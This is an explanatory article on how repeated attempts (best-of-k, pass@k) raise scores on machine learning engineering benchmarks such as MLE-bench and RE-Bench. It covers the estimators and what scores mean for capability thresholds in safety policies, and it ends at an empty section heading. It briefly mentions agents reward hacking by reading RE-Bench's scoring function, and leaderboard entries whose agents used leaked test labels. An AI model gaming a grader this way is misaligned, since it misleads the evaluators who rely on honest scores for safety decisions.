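# Best-of-k sampling and hidden capability in machine learning engineering evaluations

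## How machine learning engineering tests are scored

Best-of-k sampling means running an AI system k times on the same task and keeping the run with the highest score. It works best when a program can score each result, which is true of many machine learning engineering tasks. Engineers in this field prepare data, train models, find out why a model does badly, and make it more accurate or faster. Researchers can give an AI agent several hours to do this work and then score the result with a program.

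Developers usually publish a single-attempt score from such a test, which is the average result when the agent tries each task once. Someone who can pay for ten attempts and keep the best one may get better results from the same model. The size of the improvement depends on how the test produces its scores, who sees them, and when.

An agent here means a language model and its scaffold, the program that lets the model run code, use tools and work over many steps. The model proposes an action, such as starting a training script, and the scaffold carries it out and returns the output to the model. An attempt is one complete, independent run of an agent on a task, ending in something a program can score.

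### One competition in detail

Kaggle is a website that hosts machine learning competitions. In 2020 SIIM, a society for medical imaging informatics, ran one there with the International Skin Imaging Collaboration. Competitors received 33,126 labelled images of skin lesions and some information about the patients, and had to build a model that detects melanoma, a type of skin cancer. They then ran the model on 10,982 further images whose labels the organisers withheld. More than 3,300 teams took part.

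The score was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen malignant image above a randomly chosen benign one. Guessing scores about 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The AUC can take any value in between, and a slightly better model usually gets a slightly higher score.

A team cannot use the organisers' labels to check whether a change to its model helped, so it sets aside part of its own labelled data. *Identifying Melanoma Images using EfficientNet Ensemble* (Ha, Liu and Liu, 2020) describes the contest's winning entry, which used five-fold cross-validation. The team split the labelled images into five parts, trained on four, tested on the fifth, and rotated until every image had served once as a test image. A score computed on data set aside in this way is called a validation score, and the competitor can see it while working. The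 official result depends on the hidden test score, which comes from data the competitor never sees. The winning entry combined 18 models and had a validation score of 0.9600 and a hidden test score of 0.9490.

That small difference makes the validation score look more reliable than it is. Only 1.76% of the 2020 training images showed a malignant lesion, so a few images could move the AUC. Ha and colleagues added images from earlier years, in which malignant cases were ten times as common, to make their measurements more stable. Even so, two of their 18 models had nearly identical validation scores on the 2020 images, 0.9444 and 0.9443, but hidden test scores of 0.9408 and 0.9266. That gap in test scores is more than half the difference between the best and worst of the 18 models.

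During a contest, Kaggle also shows competitors a public leaderboard with scores on part of the hidden data, and it keeps a private leaderboard for the final ranking. In the melanoma contest, the public scores were so noisy that the winners ignored them while developing their models.

### MLE-bench

In *MLE-bench*, Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) turned 75 Kaggle competitions into a test for AI agents. They started from 5,673 finished competitions, dropped those that Kaggle users had organised, and screened the remaining 586 by hand. The 75 they kept include image, text, audio and tabular problems. They estimated that an experienced engineer could produce a sensible solution to 22 of them in under two hours, excluding model training time, while 15 would take more than ten hours. The code repository, *mle bench*, lists the melanoma contest among the easy 22.

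Kaggle often keeps the test labels secret even after a contest ends. In those cases Chan and colleagues made a new hidden test set from part of the public training data, usually a tenth, so agents are scored on different test data from the human competitors. The team checked that sample entries scored similarly on the old and new test sets, and expects scores to be comparable on average. For the melanoma contest, they took two of the 16 files of training images, about 4,100 pictures. If malignant lesions are as rare there as in the whole set, only about seventy of those pictures show one, so chance can affect the official score considerably.

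In each attempt, the agent gets the competition's description and data, and a computer with 36 virtual processor cores, 440 GB of memory and a single Nvidia A10 graphics processor (GPU) with 24 GB of memory. It has at most 24 hours to save a file of predictions in a fixed location. The rules forbid it to look up other people's solutions online or to write predictions from its own knowledge, since a language model may have memorised the labels. A language model checks the logs for rule-breaking, and plagiarism software compares the agent's code with the 50 top public notebooks for the competition. One pass through all 75 competitions takes up to 1,800 GPU-hours, which is one reason evaluators hesitate to repeat such tests.

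During the attempt, an agent on MLE-bench can send its submission file to a server any number of times. The server checks whether the file is valid, for example whether it has the right columns, and returns an error message if not, but it gives no score. To estimate its score, the agent has to build its own validation set. Kaggle's human competitors could often make up to five scored submissions a day to the public leaderboard.

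After the attempt, a grading program computes the hidden test score and compares it with the private leaderboard of the original contest. Kaggle gives bronze, silver and gold medals by rank, with cut-offs that depend on the number of teams. With 1,000 teams or more, bronze goes to the top 10% and silver to the top 5%. To earn a medal in the melanoma contest, an agent therefore needs a score that would have placed it among roughly the first 330 teams. With 250 to 999 teams, bronze goes to the top 100, and in smaller contests to the top 40%. The headline result of MLE-bench is the percentage of attempts that earn any medal.

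This last step discards information, because the AUC is a continuous score but the medal rate records only whether that score reached the medal threshold. An agent that improves from far below bronze to just below it does not raise its medal rate, and neither does one that improves from bronze to gold. Chan and colleagues also report the raw scores, which show these gains, but an average over 75 different metrics would mean little.

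### RE-Bench

METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, built RE-Bench from seven open-ended research engineering problems, which it calls environments. Each starts with a weak but working solution, and the task is to improve it as far as possible. One problem is to write a faster kernel, a small program that runs on a GPU. Another is to train a language model using only a restricted set of operations. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that 61 human experts made 71 eight-hour attempts at the same problems.

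In the Optimize LLM Foundry environment, for example, the agent receives a script that fine-tunes a language model (trains an existing model further on new data) and has to make the script run faster. It might distribute the work better across the available GPUs or remove unnecessary computation. The new script must still do the training, and the weights it produces (the numbers that make up the trained model) must match those from the original script to within a fixed tolerance. The score is the logarithm of the running time, so halving the time changes the score by the same amount whether the script began at 300 seconds or at 100.

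To compare environments with different units, evaluators rescale each score so that the starting solution gets 0 and a reference solution written by a human expert gets 1. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), the document published with that model, gives the figures for this task: the script took 300 seconds at the start, the human reference took 94, and the model got it down to 47. For a running time of t seconds the rescaled score is

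(log 300 − log t) / (log 300 − log 94)

and 47 seconds comes to about 1.6. Google DeepMind describes the result as double the human baseline, which fits the ratio of the running times better than it fits this formula. Either way, the scale has no ceiling at the human level.

Agents on RE-Bench can run the scoring program during an attempt, as the human experts could. In the fine-tuning task, an agent can change the script, time it, and keep or discard the change based on the same measure that determines its official score. An agent on MLE-bench has to estimate its score itself. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) adds that agents on RE-Bench could read the entire scoring function, which also makes the function easier to cheat.

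RE-Bench scores can also be reduced to pass or fail. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) did this for each attempt in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* because they needed pass or fail results to estimate how long a task AI models can complete. They set the pass mark for each environment at the average score of the human runs that lasted seven to nine hours. Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, clears that mark about 97% of the time, according to the results table on Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page. With a pass rate that high, pass or fail results can hardly show whether the model's successor is better, though a measure such as a script's running time still can.

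*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, groups MLE-bench and RE-Bench with several similar tests because all of them are graded mechanically, without anyone having to judge whether the work looks good. The grade is based on performance on held-out data, a competition rank, or a score under a time limit.

### Two other kinds of test

Many of the best-known AI tests consist of questions with fixed answers. GPQA Diamond covers graduate-level science, and Humanity's Last Exam covers a wide range of academic subjects. Kwa and colleagues used a much simpler multiple-choice question about which of four files is a shell script, with the options "run.sh", "run.txt", "run.py" and "run.md". The evaluator marks each answer right or wrong against a key, so one answer can't be 3% better than another. A user without the key has no validation score for choosing among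 repeated answers, so asking again helps less than it does in engineering.

Tests of hazardous skills, such as breaking into computer systems, often end in a plain pass or fail. METR's HCAST, a set of 189 software tasks, contains some of these tests. *Think Fast* (2026) describes the public portion, which includes a capture-the-flag exercise. The agent attacks a deliberately vulnerable program by injecting database commands, and passes if it obtains a secret. Most HCAST tasks are scored either 0 or 1, so an agent that found the weak point but failed to exploit it gets the same 0 as one that never started. The attacker can see when it has succeeded in an exercise like this, but not in every hazardous task, which matters when trying to pick out the one good attempt among many.

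### Why developers run these tests

A model that can do a machine learning engineer's work might speed up the development of its own successors. Chan and colleagues built MLE-bench with this in mind. They warn that if innovations arrive faster than people can understand their effects, developers may produce models capable of catastrophic harm before learning to secure and control them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have a written safety policy that covers the automation of AI research and ties precautions to what a model can do. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) quotes Anthropic's threshold, which concerns compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year".

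No benchmark measures that directly, so evaluators use engineering tests as a warning sign. METR ran OpenAI's o3 on RE-Bench and HCAST before the model's release. Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold below each capability level it considers critical. If a model stays below the alert threshold, the company assumes that no model it develops before the next round of testing will reach the critical level. In February 2026, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 1.27 on RE-Bench, which it judged to be below the threshold for machine learning research.

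Scores on these tests can overstate or understate what a model can do. Kaggle problems come with a clear statement, clean data and a given metric, while in real AI research, as Chan and colleagues point out, working out the data and the metric is part of the problem. A high medal rate may therefore overstate how much research a model could automate. A score can also be too low because the evaluator used the model badly. This error is more worrying for a safety decision, because the developer would hold back precautions that are already needed.

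### Elicitation and hidden capability

Elicitation is evaluators' term for their effort to get a model's best performance. It covers the prompts, tools, time and number of attempts they give the model, and it can change a result a great deal. Chan and colleagues ran GPT-4o on MLE-bench under three scaffolds, and it won medals in 0.8% of attempts with MLAB, 4.4% with OpenHands and 8.7% with AIDE. MLAB and OpenHands are general-purpose scaffolds, and with them the agent tended to end its run early, sometimes within minutes, despite instructions to use the full 24 hours. AIDE, a scaffold built for Kaggle problems, searches a tree of candidate solutions and keeps prompting the model for improvements until time runs out or it has 500 candidates.

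Extra resources don't always raise scores. GPT-4o under AIDE did about as well with no GPU (9.1%) or two (10.2%) as with one, and in the logs that the team read, the agent never tried to use the second GPU. But better scaffolds have continued to raise scores. On the leaderboard in *mle bench*, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro won medals in 43.6% of attempts under a scaffold called Famou-Agent in October 2025, and in 59.6% under the scaffold's next version that December, with 24 hours per attempt both times. Elicitation also improves results on knowledge questions. Google DeepMind reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 44.4% on Humanity's Last Exam without tools and 51.4% with web search and code.

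Hidden capability here means performance that a model can deliver without retraining but that the reported test result does not show. An evaluator who had tried GPT-4o only under MLAB would have reported a medal rate of 0.8% and missed the further eight points that AIDE got from the same weights. The term does not imply that the model intends to conceal anything. The amount of hidden capability depends on what the evaluator tried before publishing a number, so it is not a fixed property of the model.

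## What pass@k and best-of-k measure

The number of attempts is the easiest part of elicitation to change, since the evaluator only has to run the same agent again. Pass@k and best-of-k both measure how results improve with more attempts. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts meets a fixed pass mark, such as the bronze threshold on MLE-bench. Best-of-k is the expected highest score among k attempts. It needs no pass mark, but the scores must be fine-grained enough to rank the attempts.

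Suppose an agent passes a task with probability p each time it tries, and no attempt influences another. All k attempts then fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

For best-of-k, let X₁, …, Xₖ be the scores of k independent attempts at the same task. Then

best-of-k = E[max(X₁, …, Xₖ)]

where E stands for the average over many repetitions of the whole procedure. Both quantities belong to a single task, and a benchmark reports their average over its tasks. Both also take for granted that someone can tell which attempt was best, which a user often can't.

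### Estimating pass@k

An evaluator doesn't know p. What the evaluator has is a record of n attempts, of which c passed. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, faced this problem when they tested Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs, on 164 short Python exercises with automatic tests. They could have drawn k programs per exercise and counted the exercises with at least one working program, but that count depends heavily on which k programs happen to come out. Instead they drew 200 programs per exercise and computed

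1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n, so the fraction is the share of possible groups of k attempts that contain only failures. For example, if an agent passes one of ten attempts, there are 45 ways to choose eight of the ten, and nine of them leave out the success. The estimate of pass@8 is then 1 − 9/45, or 80%.

Substituting the observed success rate c/n for p underestimates pass@k on average for k > 1. In the example, the substitution gives 1 − 0.9^8, or 57%, while the formula gives 80%. If the agent's true chance of success is 10%, 57% is exactly right. But an agent with that chance fails all ten attempts 35% of the time, and both methods then estimate pass@8 as zero. To be right on average, an estimate must therefore be too high in some of the cases where the agent succeeds at least once. Averaged over all possible outcomes of ten attempts,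 the formula gives 57% and the substitution gives 45%.

An estimate is unbiased if it is right on average. The shortcut is biased because it amounts to drawing k attempts from the pool of n and putting each one back, so the same failure can count several times. Chen and colleagues found that some bias remained even when n was more than five times k. The shortcut also distorts comparisons, since an agent can look better merely because its evaluator ran it more often.

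If no attempt passed, the unbiased formula gives zero for every k, and the usual standard error is also zero. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, point out that neither zero proves the task is beyond the agent. The formula also requires at least k attempts, so five runs per task can't give pass@60. Estimating it from fewer runs requires a model of how success chances differ between tasks, the approach used in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025). Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, fitted such a model to ten attempts per task and used it to predict the average of pass@1 through pass@60. Their predictions were off by 2.9 percentage points on average, compared with 5.1 for the shortcut. They still recommend the unbiased formula whenever there are enough attempts.

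Chan and colleagues applied the same formula to MLE-bench, counting an attempt as a pass if it earned a medal. They calculated a score for each competition, averaged the scores across competitions, and reported the average only for k up to half the number of attempts they had.

### Estimating best-of-k

Best-of-k has a matching formula, which *ProofOptimizer* (2025), a paper on training language models to simplify mathematical proofs, derives in an appendix. Sort the n scores from the lowest, x(1), to the highest, x(n). The estimate is the sum, over i from 1 to n, of

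C(i−1, k−1) / C(n, k) × x(i)

The attempt in position i is the best of a group of k exactly when the other k − 1 members all come from the i − 1 attempts below it, and C(i−1, k−1) counts those groups. The sum is therefore the average of the highest score over every group of k.

Take five attempts with scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9. Their mean is 0.40. They form ten pairs, and 0.9 is the higher score in four of them, 0.5 in three, 0.3 in two and 0.2 in one. Best-of-2 is therefore

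(1 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.3 + 3 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.9) / 10 = 0.59

The same calculation gives 0.72 for best-of-3, 0.82 for best-of-4 and 0.90 for best-of-5. When every score is either 0 or 1, the formula becomes the pass@k formula, because the best score in a group is 1 whenever the group contains a success.

Best-of-2 can also be estimated with a biased shortcut, drawing each pair with replacement. One pair in five then contains the same attempt twice, which lowers the estimate to 0.55. *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2021) nevertheless recommends the shortcut. The paper studies the case where researchers train a model under many different settings and report the best result. In its simulations, the unbiased formula's estimates varied most from one set of runs to the next. In a comparison of two text classifiers with 15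 to 30 runs each, the unbiased formula also ranked the worse classifier higher more often than the shortcut did.

That comparison set k equal to n, the hardest case for the unbiased formula. There is then only one possible group of runs, so the estimate is the highest observed score, and a single lucky run can determine it. When k is at most half of n, the formula averages over many groups, so an evaluator who wants a steady best-of-3 figure should run each task more than three times.

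### Spread and the shape of the scores

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critique of AI rankings, proves that the expected best score from several attempts at a task exceeds the mean exactly when the scores vary. The gap depends on how widely they vary. For normally distributed scores, the expected best of k attempts is above the mean by about 0.56 standard deviations at k = 2, 1.03 at k = 4, 1.42 at k = 8 and 1.77 at k = 16. Each doubling of k requires twice as many additional attempts as the previous doubling but raises the expected best score by less.

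A normal distribution gives a fair first guess at the best-of-k gain for real agents. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had coding agents improve a program that predicts which flights will leave late, and ran each of six pairings of agent and model 52 times. The standard deviation between identical runs was typically 0.0107 AUC. A normal distribution puts best-of-3 about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, which predicts a gain of 0.009. After the researchers discarded runs that broke the data rules and chose among the rest by validation score, the actual gain was 0.0081.

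Because the gain grows with the spread, best-of-k can rank two agents differently from the mean. For example, if agent A has a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.02, and agent B has a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.10, A is still slightly ahead at best-of-2, but B leads by 0.55 to 0.52 at best-of-4.

*AutoLab* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found reversals of this kind. In each of its 36 tasks, an agent gets three attempts to improve working but unoptimised code, and each attempt is scored from 0 to 1. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a higher average score than Kimi K2.6 (0.50 against 0.46) but a slightly lower best-of-3 score (0.59 against 0.60). GPT-5.4 and Grok-4-20 had similar averages, 0.36 and 0.35, but their best-of-3 scores were 0.53 and 0.44. Because each best-of-3 score is based on only three attempts per task (k equals n), a difference as small as 0.01 could be chance.

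The standard deviation alone doesn't determine how much best-of-k adds, because scores may not follow a normal distribution. Suppose nine attempts in ten score 0.30 and the tenth uses a much better method and scores 0.90. The mean is 0.36 and the standard deviation is 0.18. Best-of-2 adds only 0.3 standard deviations, less than under a normal distribution, because two attempts will usually miss the better method. Best-of-16 adds 2.4, well above the normal figure of 1.77. If instead nine attempts in ten score 0.90 and the tenth scores 0.30, the standard deviation is still 0.18, but the mean is 0.84 and no number of attempts can add more than 0.06.

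Long upper tails seem most likely when a task depends on one idea. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) reports four runs of an agent on each of several scientific modelling problems. In one problem, the result depended on finding a non-obvious way to restate the training objective, and the agent found it in two of the four runs. Where the gains came from ordinary engineering, the runs mostly reached similar results.

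A large spread can also come from attempts that break down. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) gave an agent the code and baseline methods from five recent machine learning papers, withheld each paper's own method, and asked it to beat the baselines. On a task about processing texts in materials science, the agent's best of three attempts scored 41.85 points. The other two produced no valid result and counted as zero, so the average was 13.95, a third of the best score. The baseline the agent started with scored 84.40, about twice as much as its best attempt.

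Best-of-k raises scores only when attempts at the same task vary. Benchmark results also vary because some tasks are harder than others, but repeated attempts don't benefit from that variation. If differences between tasks account for three quarters of the overall variance, the standard deviation within a task is half the overall standard deviation, so the gain from best-of-k is half of what the overall figure suggests.

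Attempts at one task can also be more alike than they appear. Garikaparthi and colleagues examined more than 20 runs on a task about teaching a model new things without making it forget old ones. The agent gave its methods different names, but they all combined small add-on weight matrices with a penalty for changing important weights. If that approach is poor, 20 attempts will explore little more than one.

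An evaluator can sometimes increase the variety of a model's programs by raising its temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is. For one mid-sized version of Codex, Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 was best for pass@1 and 0.8 was best for pass@100. The higher temperature makes a typical program worse but the set of programs more diverse. The pass@1 and pass@100 scores in a paper may therefore describe the same model at different temperatures.

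### Why the average success rate does not fix pass@k

If an agent has a 10% chance of solving every task, its pass@8 is 57%. If it instead has a 50% chance on a fifth of the tasks and no chance on the rest, its average success rate is still 10%, but its pass@8 is only 20%, because in eight attempts it solves nearly all the tasks in that fifth and none of the others.

For a given average success rate, pass@k is highest when all tasks are equally hard for the agent. Putting a benchmark's average success rate into 1 − (1 − p)^k therefore tends to overstate pass@k, while applying the formula to each task's measured success rate understates it. Milletarì and Kundu advise computing pass@k for each task first and then averaging.

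Real tasks vary widely in difficulty. *AgentLens* (2026) describes a test of coding agents in which one model attempted 32 items five times each. It passed 15 every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16. *ORAgentBench* (2026), a test built from planning and optimisation problems, reports three runs of DeepSeek-V4-Pro on the same tasks in enough detail to measure the effect of unequal difficulty. The third column below shows what pass@3 would be if every task in a group had the group's average success rate.

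| Difficulty | Average success rate | Pass@3 if all tasks were equal | Actual pass@3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 39.6% | 78% | 56% (18 of 32) |
| Medium | 28.5% | 63% | 44% (18 of 41) |
| Hard | 13.7% | 36% | 32% (11 of 34) |

The model passed seven of the easy tasks on all three runs, compared with about two expected if every easy task had the same chance of success. Its successes were concentrated on tasks it could do reliably, so repeating those tasks didn't add any solved tasks. The result for the hard tasks is close to what we would expect if they all had the same chance of success, but with only 11 solved tasks, this may be a coincidence.

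Unequal chances also explain why pass@k keeps rising slowly at large k. Chen and colleagues show three exercises on which a Codex program works with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. Ten attempts will almost certainly solve the easiest, but they solve the middle one 84% of the time and the hardest 5% of the time. Even 100 attempts solve the hardest only 39% of the time. On any single problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with k, as *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains, but the overall failure rate falls much more slowly on a benchmark where many problems have very small success chances.

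At large k, pass@k mostly measures how many tasks the agent has any appreciable chance of solving. Milletarì and Kundu compared a model before and after further training on business tasks. Training clearly raised its average success rate, but the difference in pass@k was no longer statistically significant by k = 5 and had almost vanished by k = 20. This suggests that training mainly made the model more reliable on tasks it could already solve sometimes. A related measure, pass^k, measures reliability directly as the chance that all k attempts succeed.

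### What a continuous score adds to a pass mark

Pass@k depends heavily on where the pass mark lies, because a pass mark, like MLE-bench's medal threshold, discards the differences between attempts on the same side of it. For the same five scores from the earlier example, pass@2 is 90% with a mark of 0.25, 40% with a mark of 0.6 and zero with a mark of 0.95. At the lowest mark three attempts pass, and a user who knew only which ones passed would have no reason to prefer the one that scored 0.9 to the one that scored 0.3.

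A continuous score ranks successful attempts, which matters more as agents improve. An agent that passes a task 97% of the time has a pass@2 of 99.9%, so further attempts add almost nothing to pass@k, but they can still produce a faster script or a more accurate model.

*Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 agents on speeding up 32 scientific programs without changing their results. Of the 512 final programs, 472 were correct, so correctness hardly separated the agents. The benchmark scores agents by the share of running time they save. Kimi K3 scored 42.5% and GPT-6.1 Terra 37.9%, even though Kimi K3 produced a correct program for only 28 of the 32 tasks and GPT-6.1 Terra did so for all of them.

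A continuous score also gives credit for partial progress. On the test by Xu and colleagues, most results fall between the starting code and a human expert's solution. If the pass mark were set at the expert's level, all of those results would score zero, and best-of-k could not distinguish an attempt that achieved most of the expert's improvement from one that achieved none.

However, the scale affects how large a gain looks. On Accelerate Bench, a program that runs twice as fast as the original scores 0.5, one that runs ten times as fast scores 0.9, and one that runs a hundred times as fast scores 0.99. If taking the best of several attempts raises the speedup from tenfold to a hundredfold, the score rises by only 0.09. On a logarithmic scale, like that of RE-Bench's fine-tuning task, the same improvement would count as much as going from the original speed to ten times that speed.

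### How published tests count attempts

Benchmarks currently differ in whether they report the mean, median or best score from repeated attempts. For three attempts that score 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, the mean is 0.47, the median is 0.3 and the best is 0.9. MLE-bench's medal rate is a mean, normally over three runs per competition.

Garikaparthi and colleagues report both the mean and the best of three attempts (Best@3). Relative to the results in the original papers, their agent's mean score was 0.39 and its Best@3 was 0.76. Only one of its 15 attempts across the five tasks beat the baseline. That attempt, on a task about explaining time-series models, also beat the published method. A reader who saw only the Best@3 would get a very different impression of the agent from one who saw only the mean. Xu and colleagues also report both measures side by side.

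In the agentic version of WeirdML, a set of 17 unusual machine learning tasks, an agent can submit code up to five times per run. A program scores each submission on the hidden test labels, and only the best one counts. The published figures, 88.3% for GPT-5.5 and 87.9% for Claude Opus 4.7, are averages of that best result over two runs. Unlike single-attempt scores, they already include a choice among up to five submissions. They also differ from best-of-5 as used here, because one agent writes all the submissions in a run, so they are not independent.

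Liu and colleagues used another rule in version 1.0 of Accelerate Bench. Eight of the twelve agents ran three times per task, and the published score uses the run with the median result. The other four, including the top-ranked GPT-6 Astra, ran only once because of the cost. A median of three ignores a success that occurs in only one run. If an agent has a 10% chance of speeding up a program and otherwise achieves nothing, the median shows an improvement about 3% of the time, while the best of three does so 27% of the time. On the actual benchmark, the median for the eight agents differed from the mean by at most about two percentage points in either direction.

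Version 1.1 uses a single run per task for every agent. To see how much scores depend on chance, Liu and colleagues ran two agents twice more. The overall score had a standard deviation of 2.5 points for GPT-6 Astra and 4.4 points for Hy4-Preview. Both are larger than the 2.0-point gap between the two agents in the published ranking.

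## What repeated attempts add on MLE-bench

When Chan and colleagues introduced MLE-bench in October 2024, they also measured how much extra attempts help. They ran two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the newer o1-preview, under the AIDE scaffold many more times than the usual three. Each attempt could last up to 24 hours, so the 52 passes through the benchmark could take 93,600 GPU-hours.

| Model | Runs per competition | Runs with a valid submission | Pass@1 | Pass@k | Pass@k if all competitions were equally hard |
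|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 16 | 82.8% | 16.9% | 34.1% (k = 8) | 77% |
| GPT-4o | 36 | 54.9% | 8.7% | 17.0% (k = 6) | 42% |

With six attempts instead of one, each model won medals in roughly twice as many competitions. GPT-4o with six attempts won medals in about as many competitions as o1-preview did with one.

This pass@k assumes oracle selection, which means choosing the best attempt by its hidden test score. Only an evaluator, who can see those scores, could have obtained the whole gain. Someone with eight prediction files from o1-preview would have had to submit one without knowing which, if any, had reached bronze. On average, that person could have won medals in at most 34.1% of the competitions, and in fewer if they sometimes picked the wrong file.

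Chan's team also tried giving GPT-4o more resources. A second GPU made no clear difference. In another test, they raised the time limit from 24 hours to 100 and the maximum number of candidate solutions from 500 to 5,000, then graded AIDE's current best solution every hour. The agent won many of its medals in the first couple of hours and added more slowly after that, ending at 11.8%. At some points the number of medals fell because AIDE had mistakenly replaced a medal-winning solution with a worse one. The 11.8% therefore includes the effect of AIDE's selection errors, while the 17.0% for six separate attempts assumes the best attempt is always chosen.

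### Where the medals come from

If all the competitions had been equally hard, the two models would have reached pass@k scores of 77% and 42%. Both reached less than half of that, so their successes must have been concentrated in some of the competitions.

A simple model gives an idea of how concentrated the successes were. Suppose o1-preview had the same chance q of success in a share f of the competitions and no chance in the rest. Then f × q must equal its one-attempt rate of 16.9%, and f × (1 − (1 − q)^8) must equal its eight-attempt rate of 34.1%. This gives a chance of about 49% in about 34% of the competitions, or 26 of the 75. The same calculation for GPT-4o gives a chance of about 50% in 13 competitions. If the model were exact, three attempts would have taken o1-preview to about 30%, and going from eight attempts to 16 would have added almost nothing. The real chances surely vary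 more across competitions, so the success rate would probably have kept rising slowly.

Most of the shortfall in pass@8 comes from differences between competitions with the same official difficulty label. The model o1-preview won medals in 34.3% of its attempts at the 22 easy competitions, 8.8% at the 38 medium ones and 10.0% at the 15 hard ones. If all competitions with the same label were equally hard for it, pass@8 would still be about 66%.

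Results depend heavily on the type of problem. Chan and colleagues divide the results into 19 categories, and o1-preview never won a medal in eight of them, including object detection, image segmentation and video classification. GPT-4o never won one in 11 categories, even though it had more runs. In one of those 11, where the agent has to turn one image into another, o1-preview won medals in a quarter of its attempts. Repeated attempts could close the gap between the models in overall medal rate, but they did not win GPT-4o a medal in that category.

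One possible explanation is that the models had read about certain competitions during training. Chan's team checked this for GPT-4o by measuring how well the model predicted the text of each competition's main page and its most popular discussion posts. Familiarity with this text did not correlate with the agent's performance. They also rewrote all 75 descriptions to disguise their origin, and the medal rate over ten runs barely changed, from 8.5% to 8.4%. They note that training data could still have subtler effects.

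A more likely reason is that some old competitions have become easy. Agents did well where a well-known approach was enough, and they could use methods that the original competitors didn't have. More than half of o1-preview's medals were gold, which suggests that it often cleared the bronze threshold comfortably when it won one. It struggled to win medals in competitions that ended after 2022.

### How much of the gain is recovery from failed runs

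Many attempts won nothing because they produced no valid submission. GPT-4o left no submission file in 29% of its runs and an invalid one in another 16%. o1-preview left no file in under 2% of its runs, but its files were invalid just as often as GPT-4o's. Agents didn't always check their files on the validation server, although they were encouraged to in their instructions. Some runs also ended early because the agent ran a command that used up the machine's memory or disk space.

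A second attempt can easily fix this kind of failure. If GPT-4o's failures were independent, the chance of all six attempts failing would be below 1%. To estimate how much of the pass@k gain this explains, we can divide each model's single-attempt medal rate by its share of valid submissions. This gives the medal rate one attempt would achieve if it always produced a valid file, which is 20.4% for o1-preview and 15.8% for GPT-4o. On this estimate, recovery from failed runs explains about 3.5 of the 17.2 points that o1-preview gained, but about 7 of the 8.3 points that GPT-4o gained.

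The estimate for GPT-4o is probably too high. It assumes that failures are equally common in every competition, but an agent is more likely to run out of memory or time in one with a huge dataset, where it might not have won a medal anyway. Results from other scaffolds also show that valid submissions alone don't bring many medals. With OpenHands, GPT-4o produced valid submissions in 52.0% of runs, nearly as often as with AIDE, but won half as many medals. With MLAB, it produced them in 44.3% of runs and won hardly any medals.

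For o1-preview, most of the gain must come from differences between valid submissions. Only 29.4% of its attempts beat the median human competitor, and more than half produced a valid submission that did not. This matters because a user can see at once that a file is missing or invalid and run the agent again, but telling a medal-winning file from a mediocre one is much harder.

### Medal rates in 2026

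Agents now score far higher in a single attempt than they did in eight attempts in 2024. As of mid-February 2026, the highest score on Chan and colleagues' public leaderboard without known use of leaked answers was 61.3% across all 75 competitions. Two systems built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, MLEvolve and PiEvolve, reached that score, and MLEvolve took only 12 hours per attempt. Two other entries scored higher, at 77.8% and 62.7%, but their developers acknowledge that the agents used leaked test labels. In four of the competitions, the files given to agents reveal test answers, and the maintainers have delayed fixing them to avoid invalidating earlier results.

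Because the full benchmark is expensive, many evaluators use a subset of 30 competitions that OpenAI chose for its report on GPT-5. The subset is harder than the full benchmark, with only five easy competitions. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) compared their own system from Meta with several others on this subset. The table shows some of the results after 24 hours. The percentile is the average position on the human leaderboard, where 100 means first place.

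| System | Language model | Any medal | Gold medal | Percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CobraAgent | Gemini 3.1 Pro and Flash | 78.9% | 16.7% | 72.7 |
| AIRA2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.2% | 41.1% | 81.5 |
| MARS+ | Gemini 3.0 Pro | 64.4% | 24.4% | 69.9 |
| AIBuildAI | Claude Opus 4.6 | 64.4% | 12.2% | 68.2 |
| FM-Agent 2.0 | Gemini 3.0 Pro | 61.1% | 36.7% | 69.6 |
| AIRA2 | Gemini 3.0 Pro | 57.8% | 32.2% | 71.8 |

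AIRA2 had eight powerful GPUs for each competition and the others had one or two, so the table doesn't show which design is best. Much simpler agents also do well. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) gave a model basic tools for editing files and running code, and told it to keep working for 24 hours on one GPU. The open-weight models GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 won medals in 62.5% and 60.0% of attempts on nearly the same 30 competitions, with four faulty ones repaired.

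A single attempt by such a system already involves a lot of trial and error. With the model DeepSeek V4 Flash, for example, MLEvolve tried about 63 candidate solutions in a 24-hour run and submitted the one with the best validation score. AIDE worked similarly in 2024. Pass@1 on MLE-bench has therefore always included selection among candidates within a run, and pass@k measures what further independent runs add.

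### Repeated attempts with current models

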